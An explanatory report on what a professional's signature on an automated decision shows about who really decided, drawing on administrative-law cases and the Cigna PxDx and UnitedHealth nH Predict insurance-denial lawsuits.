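# Claims That a Qualified Professional Made an Automated Decision, and What They Show About Who Decided

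## What it means to say that a professional made the decision

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, it sends the patient a letter giving the reason, and the letter may carry the signature of a doctor the insurer employs as a medical director. Software may have compared the claim with the insurer's rules beforehand and proposed the refusal. Visa offices, grant agencies and debt-collection law firms can work in much the same way, with software or junior staff preparing a result and a person with a licence or a public office signing it. If anyone complains, the organisation can answer that a qualified person made the decision.

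A doctor's genuine signature on a denial letter proves that she adopted the refusal as her own. This act, whether done with a pen or a click, is a sign-off. It is weak evidence of anything that came before it, because the patient would receive the same letter whether the doctor spent an hour with the patient's records or approved a long list of refusals at once. Doctors at the insurer Cigna signed denials in batches this way.

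In this report, a formal claim is a signature, attestation, contract term, rule or public statement that attributes a decision to a named or qualified person. The nominal decision-maker is the person named in that claim, whatever that person actually did.

### Four kinds of formal claim

The signed letter is a report. It describes something that has already happened, and it is false if the doctor decided nothing.

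If an insurer promises in a health plan that physicians will decide which treatments are medically necessary, a patient may be able to sue if the insurer breaks that promise. But the promise is not evidence of what the insurer did with a particular claim. The same is true of requirements, such as a regulation that only a clinician may refuse care. Yet organisations accused of leaving decisions to software cite their contracts and regulations as if these were records of what happened.

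The fourth kind is a legal fiction. A legislature can provide that a computer's act counts as an official's act, as Australia's has done in several statutes. Evidence that the official was on holiday that day does not refute such a claim, because its legal effect does not depend on what the official did.

### Real influence and the four questions

A person has real influence on a decision if the outcome would have been different had they judged the same facts differently.

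A reviewer can pass the test while agreeing with the software every time. An override occurs when a person replaces the software's proposed result with another, and the override rate is the share of proposed results that reviewers change. A rate of one per cent could come from a careful doctor checking good proposals or a careless doctor checking nothing, so the rate alone cannot show who decided. Influence over a rule is also different from influence over a case. A doctor who wrote the insurer's criteria has shaped thousands of refusals, but she has not judged any patient whose condition the criteria fail to describe.

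Nobody can rerun a past decision with a different judgement to see whether the outcome would change. But an investigator can usually establish whether the professional had the conditions for real influence: access to the relevant inputs, the power to change the output, enough time, and technical permission to override. A signature can be genuine even if any of these was missing, as some invented cases show.

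- **Relevant inputs** are the facts about the individual case that a competent professional would need in order to judge it. A doctor reviews a request for a spinal scan. Her screen shows the billing code, the insurer's rule and the proposed refusal, but not the clinic note recording that the patient has lost feeling in both legs. She signs.
- **Power to change the output** depends on the organisation. A housing officer reads every application in full and thinks that a dozen families qualify. His director has ordered him to refuse everyone on a list, and the families are on it. He signs the refusals.
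- **Time.** A lawyer has four hours in which to approve 300 lawsuits, which leaves 48 seconds for each. She has every document and full authority to reject any of them. She signs all 300.
- **Technical permission** is the ability, within the software and its user rights, to enter a result other than the one proposed. A visa officer has the legal power to grant a visa, and nobody has told him to refuse. His account gives him a button to confirm the refusal and no button to reverse it. He confirms.

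A reviewer needs the inputs and enough time to form a sound judgement, and the power and permission to act on it. Having all four does not guarantee real influence, because the reviewer may still approve a mistake through automation bias. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong, and experimenters have measured how often professionals do so.

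### Answering for a decision and shaping it

A person is answerable for a decision if they must explain it, defend it and bear the consequences if it was wrong. The law can make someone answerable in advance, regardless of who will do the thinking. Whether someone had real influence over a decision depends on the facts of the particular case. The same person often has both, as when a surgeon decides to operate and answers for the operation, but a person can have either without the other. In the example above, the housing director decided the families' cases without signing anything, but the officer who signed may be the one they sue.

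Large organisations deliberately have some people make decisions that formally belong to others. One way is delegated authority, in which the holder of a legal power to decide passes it to another person within stated limits. Without some such arrangement, the head of a ministry would have to read every file. British law also lets civil servants exercise powers given to ministers. Under wartime regulations of 1939, a civil servant decided to requisition a factory belonging to a company named Carltona, although the power to do so belonged to a minister, the First Commissioner of Works. The case note *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* records the company's objection that a person who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in 1943, because ministers had too many functions to exercise them all in person. The textbook chapter *The grounds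 of challenge* reproduces Lord Greene's comment on officials acting for ministers: "Public business could not be carried on if that were not the case."

Under the Carltona principle, an official's act counts as the minister's own. The statement "the minister decided" can therefore be legally true even if the minister has never heard of the matter. The minister remains answerable for the decision, because the principle covers officials for whom the minister accepts responsibility.

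Authorising an official to make a decision does not settle whether that official made it. The House of Lords considered this question in *Oladehinde v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1990). The Home Secretary had authorised 14 of the country's 52 immigration inspectors to take the first decision to deport someone. In each of two cases, a more junior immigration officer interviewed a man after his arrest and reported by telephone to an inspector, who authorised the notice of intention to deport. The men argued that the inspectors had rubber-stamped what the officers had already decided. Lord Griffiths expressed "some unease" about decisions by telephone and thought a written report much more satisfactory. But both inspectors had sworn that they received full oral reports and took the decisions personally. The men's lawyers had not applied to cross-examine them, and the judges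 accepted the inspectors' evidence.

Parliament can also require a minister to decide in person. The appellant in the UK Supreme Court case *R v Adams* (2020) had been convicted twice of trying to escape from detention without trial in Northern Ireland. A Minister of State, who ranks below the Secretary of State, had made the 1973 order for his detention. The legislation covered making and signing such an order in separate paragraphs, and the judges saw no obvious reason for this if any authorised minister could do both. They held that the Secretary of State had to consider each case personally, because of that wording and the gravity of a power to detain people without trial, perhaps indefinitely. The order was therefore invalid, and the court quashed the convictions. Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. The think tank Policy Exchange argued in *Reversing the Supreme Court's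 judgment in R v Adams* that it put the general application of Carltona in doubt, while Paul Daly, in Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona?* (2020), thought it consistent with the earlier cases.

### The Morgan cases

American courts faced the same problem in a dispute over livestock trading fees. In June 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture signed an order setting the maximum rates that market agencies could charge for buying and selling animals at the Kansas City stockyards. The law allowed him to do this only after a "full hearing". In the order, he claimed "careful consideration of the entire record". The agencies alleged in fifty lawsuits that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew only what his staff had told him in private. The trial court struck out the allegation before the agencies could try to prove it.

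In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, refusing to treat the Secretary's description of his own procedure as conclusive: "Otherwise the statutory conditions could be set at naught by mere assertion." An Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument but took no responsibility for the order, while the Secretary took responsibility but, according to the agencies, had heard nothing. If one official had both heard the case and made the order, the Court would have faced only a question of delegation, but on that account no official had done both. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," because the duty to weigh evidence was personal, like a judge's.

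Hughes did not require the Secretary to sit through the testimony. An examiner could take the evidence and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, provided that the person who made the findings then considered and appraised the evidence behind them. The rule applied only to proceedings resembling a trial, which the Court distinguished from ordinary executive action.

The case went back for trial, where the Secretary testified, giving an unusually full account of what he did before signing the order. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistics. The Secretary read parts of it to get the general idea. He read the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument at home, and conferred several times with officials. The Bureau of Animal Industry, the part of the department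 that had conducted the case against the agencies, had written 180 findings. He changed some of the rates and accepted the findings. He said the order represented "my own independent reactions to the findings of the men in the Bureau".

The Secretary met the test of real influence to some extent, because he could alter the rates and did alter some, including, according to the government's lawyers, three of the most important items. The agencies called the changes unimportant and said that altering a few figures did not prove he had weighed the evidence. The Court assumed that he understood the evidence well enough, and agreed with the government that judges should not "probe the mental processes" of an official who had given the hearing the law required. It struck the order down because the agencies had never seen the Bureau's proposed findings and so could not answer them. A month later,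 when the justices refused to rehear the case, they said more bluntly that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings on his own consideration of the evidence.

The dispute resumed over money that the market agencies had paid into court while they challenged the first order. This time the trial court let them question the Secretary about how he had reached his new decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that lawyers should not have asked him how he reached his conclusions, including how, and how far, he studied the record and what he discussed with subordinates. The justices reasoned that courts and government agencies should respect each other's independence.

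The 1941 ruling left the 1936 duty in place but stopped lawyers from asking the nominal decision-maker whether he saw the relevant inputs, and for how long. Challengers therefore lost the most direct way of showing that an official had neglected the duty.

### The presumption of regularity

The 1941 ruling reflects a wider practice in American courts called the presumption of regularity. Courts assume that officials did what their documents say they did, until evidence shows otherwise. A signed order counts as some proof that officials first took the steps needed to make it lawful. One reason for the presumption is that government needs room to work. Another, according to the legal publication Lawfare, is that it often lets judges avoid a confrontation with the executive that they might lose. Gavoor and Platt, in *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* (2022), call the doctrine "elastic"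 and find that courts rarely explain how they use it, or whether it adds anything to the ordinary rule that whoever sues must prove the case.

Clear evidence to the contrary rebuts the presumption. A challenger who wants to question officials about their reasoning normally has to meet a higher standard, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) as a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". In that case, the Secretary of Commerce had said that he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. More than 12,000 pages of internal papers indicated that the Act had played an insignificant part, and the Court did not accept his explanation. The evidence concerned his reasons, and nobody doubted that he had made the choice himself, so the case only indirectly helps someone who suspects that the person named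 on a decision never made it.

Federal judges have become more willing to set aside the presumption of regularity since January 2025. By March 2026, the law journal Just Security had counted 90 cases in which courts expressed distrust of the government's factual statements, according to its article *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*. Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the Justice Department, argues in the Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for 'deference doctrine'* (2025) that the presumption urgently needs protecting.

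Speed is hard to use as evidence that a signer did not decide a case. The Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* found that Frederick Hess, a member of the board that hears immigration appeals, had signed more than 50 cases dated the same day, or nearly one every ten minutes over nine hours without a break. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), the First Circuit said of one such case that the hearing record alone "could not be reviewed in ten minutes". The Justice Department told the newspaper that the date on a decision was the day it was mailed, not necessarily the day it was made. Even a reliable date would not show how much of the work assistants had properly done beforehand, as the 1936 ruling allows. To establish how long a reviewer spent on a case, a challenger needs something like a log of when the file was open.

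Just Security describes the presumption as an advantage that only the government has in court. The 1941 ruling rests on respect between courts and agencies, so its reasoning does not extend to a private organisation such as an insurance company. A patient who sues an insurer must still prove the case, and the logs and user rights that would help are on the insurer's computers. But the patient's lawyer can question the doctor under oath about how long she looked at the file.

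## Cigna: doctors who signed insurance denials in batches

In April 2026, lawyers for patients began questioning representatives of Cigna under oath about PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system its doctors had used to refuse to pay hundreds of thousands of medical bills. Cigna is one of the largest American health insurers, and covers or administers plans for about 18 million people. It formally claims that a medical director decided each refusal. Most of the public evidence concerns whether those doctors had the relevant information and enough time.

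### How PxDx produced a denial

The system became widely known in March 2023, when ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The reporters had seen internal Cigna documents and interviewed former employees.

An insurer that wants to refuse a bill on medical grounds typically has a nurse screen it and a medical director review it. Former executives said this could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small bills without question. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings, built a cheaper way to refuse them with his team:

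1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would accept each one.
2. After treating a patient, a clinic sent Cigna a bill containing a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis.
3. Software compared the two codes with the list. If they matched, it could approve the bill automatically.
4. If they did not match, the software marked the bill for refusal and sent it to a medical director.
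5. The director signed a batch of refusals electronically. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.
6. Cigna sent the patient a letter, which could carry the director's signature, explaining that the treatment was "not medically necessary".

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these letters in early 2022. He had persistent bone pain, and his doctor had ordered a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. Cheryl Dopke, the medical director who signed the letter, denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month that year.

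An internal presentation from 2014 described Cigna's addition of a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. The test can reveal nerve damage from diabetes, and Cigna had been paying every claim for it. Officials estimated that listing it would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a full review cost a few hundred dollars, paying a doctor to open each file would have cost more than the refusals saved.

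Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and regulators told ProPublica they expect the doctor to examine patient records. Maryland's insurance regulator said a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system said he and his colleagues had thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers approved it.

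### The time spent on each claim

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total.

Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds. But it also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard, a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each had handled, and these counts set a limit on the time available. Dopke's total for January and February 2022 was 121,000 denials. Two months of full-time work is about 320 hours, or 1,152,000 seconds:

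1,152,000 seconds ÷ 121,000 denials ≈ 9.5 seconds per denial

This is a maximum, because it assumes she did nothing else at work. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims in the same period, which on the same assumption leaves them at most about 14 and 18 seconds per claim. Even if Dopke had worked twelve hours a day, weekends included, she would have had only about 21 seconds for each claim. At 1.2 seconds each, her denials would have taken about 40 hours, so the disputed figure is at least compatible with the scorecard.

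If the spreadsheet is accurate and Dopke handled the cases herself, the calculation shows that she could not have routinely read patients' files before refusing their claims. Former Cigna doctors said that the spreadsheet's figures were total denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them. The limit on time per case would be the same if the column counted every case a director handled, including some approvals.

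The average doesn't show how long she spent on van Terheyden's claim or any other. She could have spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 difficult cases and still had about 4.6 seconds for each of the remaining 120,000. The calculation also doesn't show that the refusals were wrong, since a few seconds may be enough to compare two codes with a list. The scorecards counted denials, so the override rate can't be calculated from them. If directors had rejected one in ten of the proposed refusals, that would be good evidence that they had real influence over the decisions, even at high speed.

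### Cigna's reply

Cigna told the reporters that their work was "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care. It declined to provide more detail. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had not worked on PxDx, doubted that the purpose was faster payment, because Cigna had already been paying these claims.

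After patients sued the company in California, Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx was an "algorithm", and also denied the allegation about the 1.2 seconds. It admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Three weeks later, both sides summarised their positions for the judge in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). Cigna's lawyers wrote that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate and did not support the patients' case in any event, but they offered no other figure.

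In that summary, Cigna said that PxDx sent mismatched claims to medical directors for "review and sign-off". It said the directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the applicable coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could approve the denial if they agreed that the service was medically unnecessary. According to Cigna, they could work efficiently because it had based its coverage policies on current medical research. Cigna added that its directors could and would overturn a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the patient needed the service.

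Muney, who became Cigna's chief medical officer, gave a different account, telling ProPublica that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". In its motion to dismiss the California case, Cigna (2024) cited the same interview to argue that PxDx was a cheap way to identify claims the company "had a right to deny".

### Whether the doctors saw the relevant inputs

Even if the directors saw everything on Cigna's list, whether those were the relevant inputs depends on what they were deciding.

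The doctors may have been checking whether a code matched a policy. A reviewer can do that with only the procedure, the diagnosis code and the policy, and it requires little medical judgement. The software had already made the same comparison, so a doctor repeating it could catch a software error but would otherwise reach the same result as the list.

The doctors may instead have been deciding whether a particular patient needed the test. In van Terheyden's case, the important facts were his persistent pain, his doctor's reasons for suspecting a deficiency and the result that confirmed it. A diagnosis code might convey the pain, but not the rest. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed for the patients in California, lists other facts a director might have found by opening a file, such as earlier operations, complications and the order of medical events. Two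 former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims sent to them for denial did not even include the patient's race or gender.

Cigna's letters told patients that their treatment was "not medically necessary", which most people would take as a judgement about their own care. Cigna can answer that its coverage policies specify when each service is medically necessary, so a claim that fails the policy is unnecessary by definition. This defence holds only if the policy covers every kind of patient who needs the service. A reviewer who sees only the codes cannot recognise a patient whom the policy wrongly leaves out.

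When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor with access to his medical records upheld the refusal because they showed no documented vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. He then took the case to an independent reviewer, and in June 2022 an outside doctor read his record and found the test medically necessary. Cigna eventually paid.

An internal Cigna document estimated that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood with no review beyond the director's sign-off.

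### The ruling in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

The California lawsuit began in July 2023, four months after the ProPublica article. By 2024 it had six named plaintiffs, all members of employers' health plans, who hoped to represent everyone whose claims Cigna had denied through PxDx. According to the complaint, Cigna's policies promised that "a Medical Director" would determine medical necessity. A similar promise is at issue in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth.

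Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because the plaintiffs' own allegation, that doctors used PxDx to deny claims, meant that doctors had made the decisions. Cigna also noted that the plans did not prescribe a particular method for deciding medical necessity and said that procedures varied with the type of service.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected this defence in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued that March. Courts sometimes defer to a plan administrator's reading of a plan, and Drozd assumed for the sake of argument that Cigna was owed the most deference. Even then, an administrator loses if its reading conflicts with the plan's plain language. He found that Cigna's did, because it would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

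The plaintiffs also relied on section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code. Under that section, only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues involved may refuse care for reasons of medical necessity. Cigna read this as a limit on which people may refuse care. It argued that the plaintiffs had not described a violation because they did not allege that anyone other than a doctor or licensed professional had reviewed their claims. Drozd disagreed because, on the facts alleged, the algorithm had denied the claims, and doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each could not "even provide oversight".

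The plaintiffs used section 1367.01(e) to support a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. Cigna replied that the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) overrides state laws that relate to employers' benefit plans. ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance, and Drozd held that section 1367.01(e) is such a law. He reasoned that, under the section, Californians can no longer accept a lower premium in exchange for letting someone or something other than a health professional judge medical necessity.

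He allowed two of the three legal claims to continue, each for only some of the plaintiffs:

| Legal claim | Continued for | Dismissed for | Main reasons for dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits wrongly denied (ERISA) | Nobody | All six | They identified no plan term entitling them to payment |
| Breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to follow the plan and serve its members (ERISA) | Dababneh, Rentsch, Abbas | Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow | PxDx had not processed their claims |
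| Unlawful business practice (California) | Dababneh, Abbas | Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow, Rentsch | PxDx had not processed the first three plaintiffs' claims; Rentsch sued too late |

Suzanne Kisting-Leung therefore dropped out of the case that bears her name. She had quoted Cigna's coverage policy to show that Cigna should have paid for her ultrasound, but Drozd pointed out that the policy "is not the plan itself". This also weakens the argument that care that fails a coverage policy is unnecessary by definition, because a policy may cover less than the plan does.

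Cigna submitted a sworn statement from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, showing that PxDx had not processed three plaintiffs' claims. She said that Cigna sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and had no such letter for any of the three. The plaintiffs suspected Cigna of routinely hiding its use of PxDx, but had no evidence to show the judge.

Randall Rentsch received a letter mentioning PxDx in 2016, after Cigna refused to pay for injections for a pinched nerve. He said he didn't learn that Cigna was using the system to review insurance claims until he read about it in 2023. Drozd held that the letter had given Rentsch enough notice to bring two of his legal claims earlier. The fiduciary claim survived because its deadline depended on what Rentsch actually knew.

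The letter refusing Samantha Dababneh payment for a vitamin D test in September 2023 came from "Cigna Healthcare" and named no doctor. Her lawyers argued that this indicated no doctor had taken part. The inference is weak, since a company can leave a doctor's name off a letter even if the doctor considered the claim carefully.

The ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that a judge at this stage decides only whether the plaintiffs have described a plausible legal claim. Drozd assumed that the complaint's figure of 1.2 seconds was true. His reading of the plans still matters because Cigna can no longer rely on the sign-off alone and will need evidence that its medical directors made the decisions they signed.

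### The lawsuits in 2026

The remaining plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint. The two sides filed the latest schedule, a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), on August 24, 2026. It names only Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses and planned to question the last of its corporate representatives in mid-October. The two sides asked Drozd to give the plaintiffs until October 29 to seek permission to represent a wider class of patients, and Cigna until January 11, 2027 to oppose that request. Trial was set for November 30, 2027.

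Another group of patients sued Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut in November 2023. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) records that in March 2024 Cigna asked the federal court there to dismiss the case, arguing that it rested on a "misleading" news article. The two sides began exchanging evidence that month and were still doing so in August 2026. The plaintiffs in both cases are using the same searches of Cigna's files, and in March 2026 the parties agreed that each Cigna witness would testify only once for both.

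## UnitedHealth: an insurance contract that said physicians would decide

UnitedHealth, another of the largest American health insurers, told members of its Medicare Advantage plans in writing that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about their care. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, and Medicare Advantage plans provide its benefits through private insurers. In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken, a member from Wisconsin, sued the company in Minnesota, and other patients and families have joined the case. They allege that a program called nH Predict decided when UnitedHealth would stop paying. Compared with the dispute over Cigna's batch denials, this one has been less about speed and more about whether staff were free to depart from the program's predictions.

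### What nH Predict does and who sees it

naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, manages post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital. It began working for UnitedHealth in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. nH Predict uses records of earlier patients in skilled nursing facilities, where people receive daily nursing or rehabilitation, to estimate how long a new patient will stay. Its report also estimates how much the patient's functioning will improve, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital.

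The fullest public account of the process is UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which the company filed with sworn statements from naviHealth managers. Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, said that the program gives its estimates to the nursing facility, the patient, the family and naviHealth's care coordinators. A case then moves through these steps:

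1. A care coordinator, who is a nurse or therapist, follows the patient during the stay. The coordinator uses the prediction to help set a date for reviewing whether the patient still needs to be there.
2. By that date, the coordinator collects records from the facility. If they show that the patient still qualifies, the coordinator can authorise more days.
3. A coordinator who cannot establish this must refer the case to a medical director, a licensed physician. Coordinators may approve care but may not refuse it.
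4. The medical director reviews the patient's clinical information and decides whether the stay still meets Medicare's criteria.
5. If the director decides that it does not, the facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which warns that covered care is ending. Patients receive a detailed explanation only if they appeal.

Medicare pays for such a stay only if the patient needs skilled care every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only in a nursing facility. The decision therefore depends on information such as this week's therapy notes and whether anyone at home can help the patient out of bed. A forecast based on similar patients describes a typical recovery, so it cannot show that this patient is recovering more slowly than they did.

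Druga's list of people who receive the estimates does not include medical directors. But she also described prior authorisation, a separate process for approving admissions to nursing facilities. From 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a prior authorisation request to a medical director. A director who saw the report could still have based her decision on the clinical notes, so the report's presence in the file is only weak evidence that she relied on it.

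The prediction can also affect a stay even if the doctor never sees it. Suppose a coordinator schedules a review for day 15 because the program predicts a 17-day stay, and would have scheduled it for day 28 if the program had predicted 30 days. The doctor has real influence over whether coverage ends on day 15, but the question came up that day because of the prediction. Druga said that coordinators are ultimately responsible for the schedule and use their clinical judgement to set it.

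### How the promise became the centre of the case

Lokken went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. According to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), UnitedHealth cut off his later care after about 19 days. Most of the other plaintiffs say the company stopped covering stays after 8 to 19 days, and one says it refused to cover any post-acute care. Their lawyers call the stories "remarkably similar". The similarity proves little by itself, because lawyers choose whom to represent and patients with similar injuries may need similar care. A better test would be to compare each patient's predicted discharge date with the date coverage ended.

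The plaintiffs originally brought seven legal claims. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of them because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on questions he would have had to consider, such as whether patients were entitled to more care. He kept the claim for breach of contract and a related claim that UnitedHealth had not performed the contract in good faith, because the court could decide both by comparing the company's conduct with its own documents. Tunheim wrote that the question would be whether the company had complied with its statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

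His ruling made the formal claim about who decides the main subject of the lawsuit. A patient cannot win merely by showing that she needed another two weeks in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth could lose over a medically correct refusal if something other than the promised staff made it.

The promise appears in the Evidence of Coverage, which sets out the terms of a member's plan. It says that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care, based on whether the care is appropriate and whether the plan covers it. This wording is looser about who decides than that of Cigna's plans, which assigned the judgement to "a Medical Director", since nurses and therapists may well count as clinical services staff. But because the decision must also rest on whether the care is appropriate, a physician who approved every cut-off that matched the prediction would arguably break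 the promise, despite meeting the requirement about who decides.

UnitedHealth's lawyers say the only remaining issue is whether nH Predict took the physicians' place, but the plaintiffs also rely on a promise to explain refusals in writing. In August 2025 the company asked to begin with evidence about the named patients alone, hoping to end the case there. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who supervises the exchange of evidence, denied the request.

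### UnitedHealth's position

In the two sides' *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a summary of the case for the court, UnitedHealth's lawyers wrote that the evidence would show that "physician medical directors, not AI" made the decisions. Druga swore that naviHealth does not use nH Predict or its reports to refuse care, and that only medical directors refuse care, by applying Medicare's criteria. Andrea Vogler, a physician who oversees the directors' training, swore that the directors review each patient's clinical information individually. New directors train for eight to twelve weeks.

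The lawyers' memorandum goes further than the sworn statements. It says that medical directors decide "without relying on nH Predict", but the paragraph it cites from Druga's statement does not contain those words. It also says that directors have "never relied on" the program to refuse prior authorisation, and cites a paragraph in which Druga describes staff running a report with each referral until 2023. Her general denial that naviHealth uses the reports to refuse care may amount to the same claim. However, her statement that only physicians make these decisions could be true even if a physician read the prediction and gave it a lot of weight. Vogler did not mention nH Predict.

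Both women described how the process is supposed to work, but neither described deciding a particular patient's case. Testimony from the director who ended Lokken's coverage about what they read that day would be stronger evidence for either side.

According to the memorandum, about 2,000 coordinators and prior-authorisation reviewers refer cases to the equivalent of 122 full-time medical directors, or roughly 16 staff for each director. If each staff member referred one case a day, a director working eight hours would have half an hour per case. If each referred five, the director would have six minutes. The memorandum does not give the number of referrals, so it does not show whether directors had plenty of time for each case or very little.

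### Pressure to follow the prediction

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from nH Predict's output, and that it evaluates care coordinators on how closely they follow it. The company denied the allegation about discipline in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The filings described here include no target, performance review or dismissal letter that documents the alleged pressure.

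An incentive can limit an employee's power to change the output even if the software accepts any number she enters. A coordinator who expects to lose her job for authorising three extra days has little practical power to authorise them. If managers set a target for the average stay, she can keep one patient ten days longer when others recover early, but she can't if they penalise every departure from the prediction.

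UnitedHealth objected to handing over coordinators' performance measures, arguing that coordinators cannot refuse care, so their incentives would not show that medical directors relied on the program. This is a reasonable point about the directors' own judgement, but coordinators decide which cases the directors see. A coordinator under pressure to shorten stays could refer a borderline patient to a director instead of authorising more days. The director could still approve the stay, and would have real influence if she did so whenever the records justified it. If she was under the same pressure, neither she nor the coordinator would be free to decide on the patient's needs alone.

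The company did agree to provide documents showing that medical directors' pay does not depend on the number or percentage of requests they approve or deny. Those documents would rule out a bonus for each refusal, but not a target for the length of patients' stays.

Personnel files may not show whether employees were punished for departing from nH Predict. Julie Karger, a personnel director at UnitedHealth, swore that the files generally leave out managers' notes and informal reprimands. A dismissal may appear only as a code meaning "voluntary" or "involuntary". Files that record no such punishment would therefore be weak evidence that nobody was punished, and emails about targets would be more informative.

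### The Senate's figures

The plaintiffs also cite an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to Estate of Gene B. Lokken, the staff found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022.

The timing fits the plaintiffs' theory, but when UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, it also handed the reviews over to naviHealth's staff and procedures. This happened in the middle of 2019, so that year is an imperfect baseline because it includes months before and after the change. UnitedHealth's lawyers add that the Senate staff examined other tools, including an "auto authorization model" and a proposed program for predicting which patients would appeal. The percentages also do not show who made the decisions, since doctors applying stricter criteria in good faith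 could have produced the same increase.

### What the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over

In January 2026 the plaintiffs asked Elkins to make UnitedHealth produce seven kinds of records. She granted much of the request on March 9 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

| Kind of record | What Elkins ordered | What she refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017, and all documents discussing nH Predict | Records about other kinds of facility, or about compliance with accepted medical standards |
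| Design of nH Predict | How it works, what its developers wanted it to do, and who they were | Data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Plans to use it for post-acute claims, and projected savings on those claims | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
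| Incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Staff identities | Staff involved in notices to 300 patients, and everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | The names of everyone involved in any notice |

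Training materials could help show whether medical directors saw the relevant inputs. A manual might include instructions to read the therapy notes first, or to put the predicted discharge date at the top of every referral. Instructions for entering a longer stay than the program predicted would be evidence that the system permitted reviewers to depart from its prediction. UnitedHealth wanted to withhold everything from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict, but Elkins thought the earlier records could provide circumstantial evidence. The plaintiffs could use them to compare what the company told its reviewers before and after it adopted the program.

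She excluded rehabilitation and long-term hospitals because Druga had sworn that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for them, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. The House of Lords treated the immigration inspectors' unchallenged statements in much the same way.

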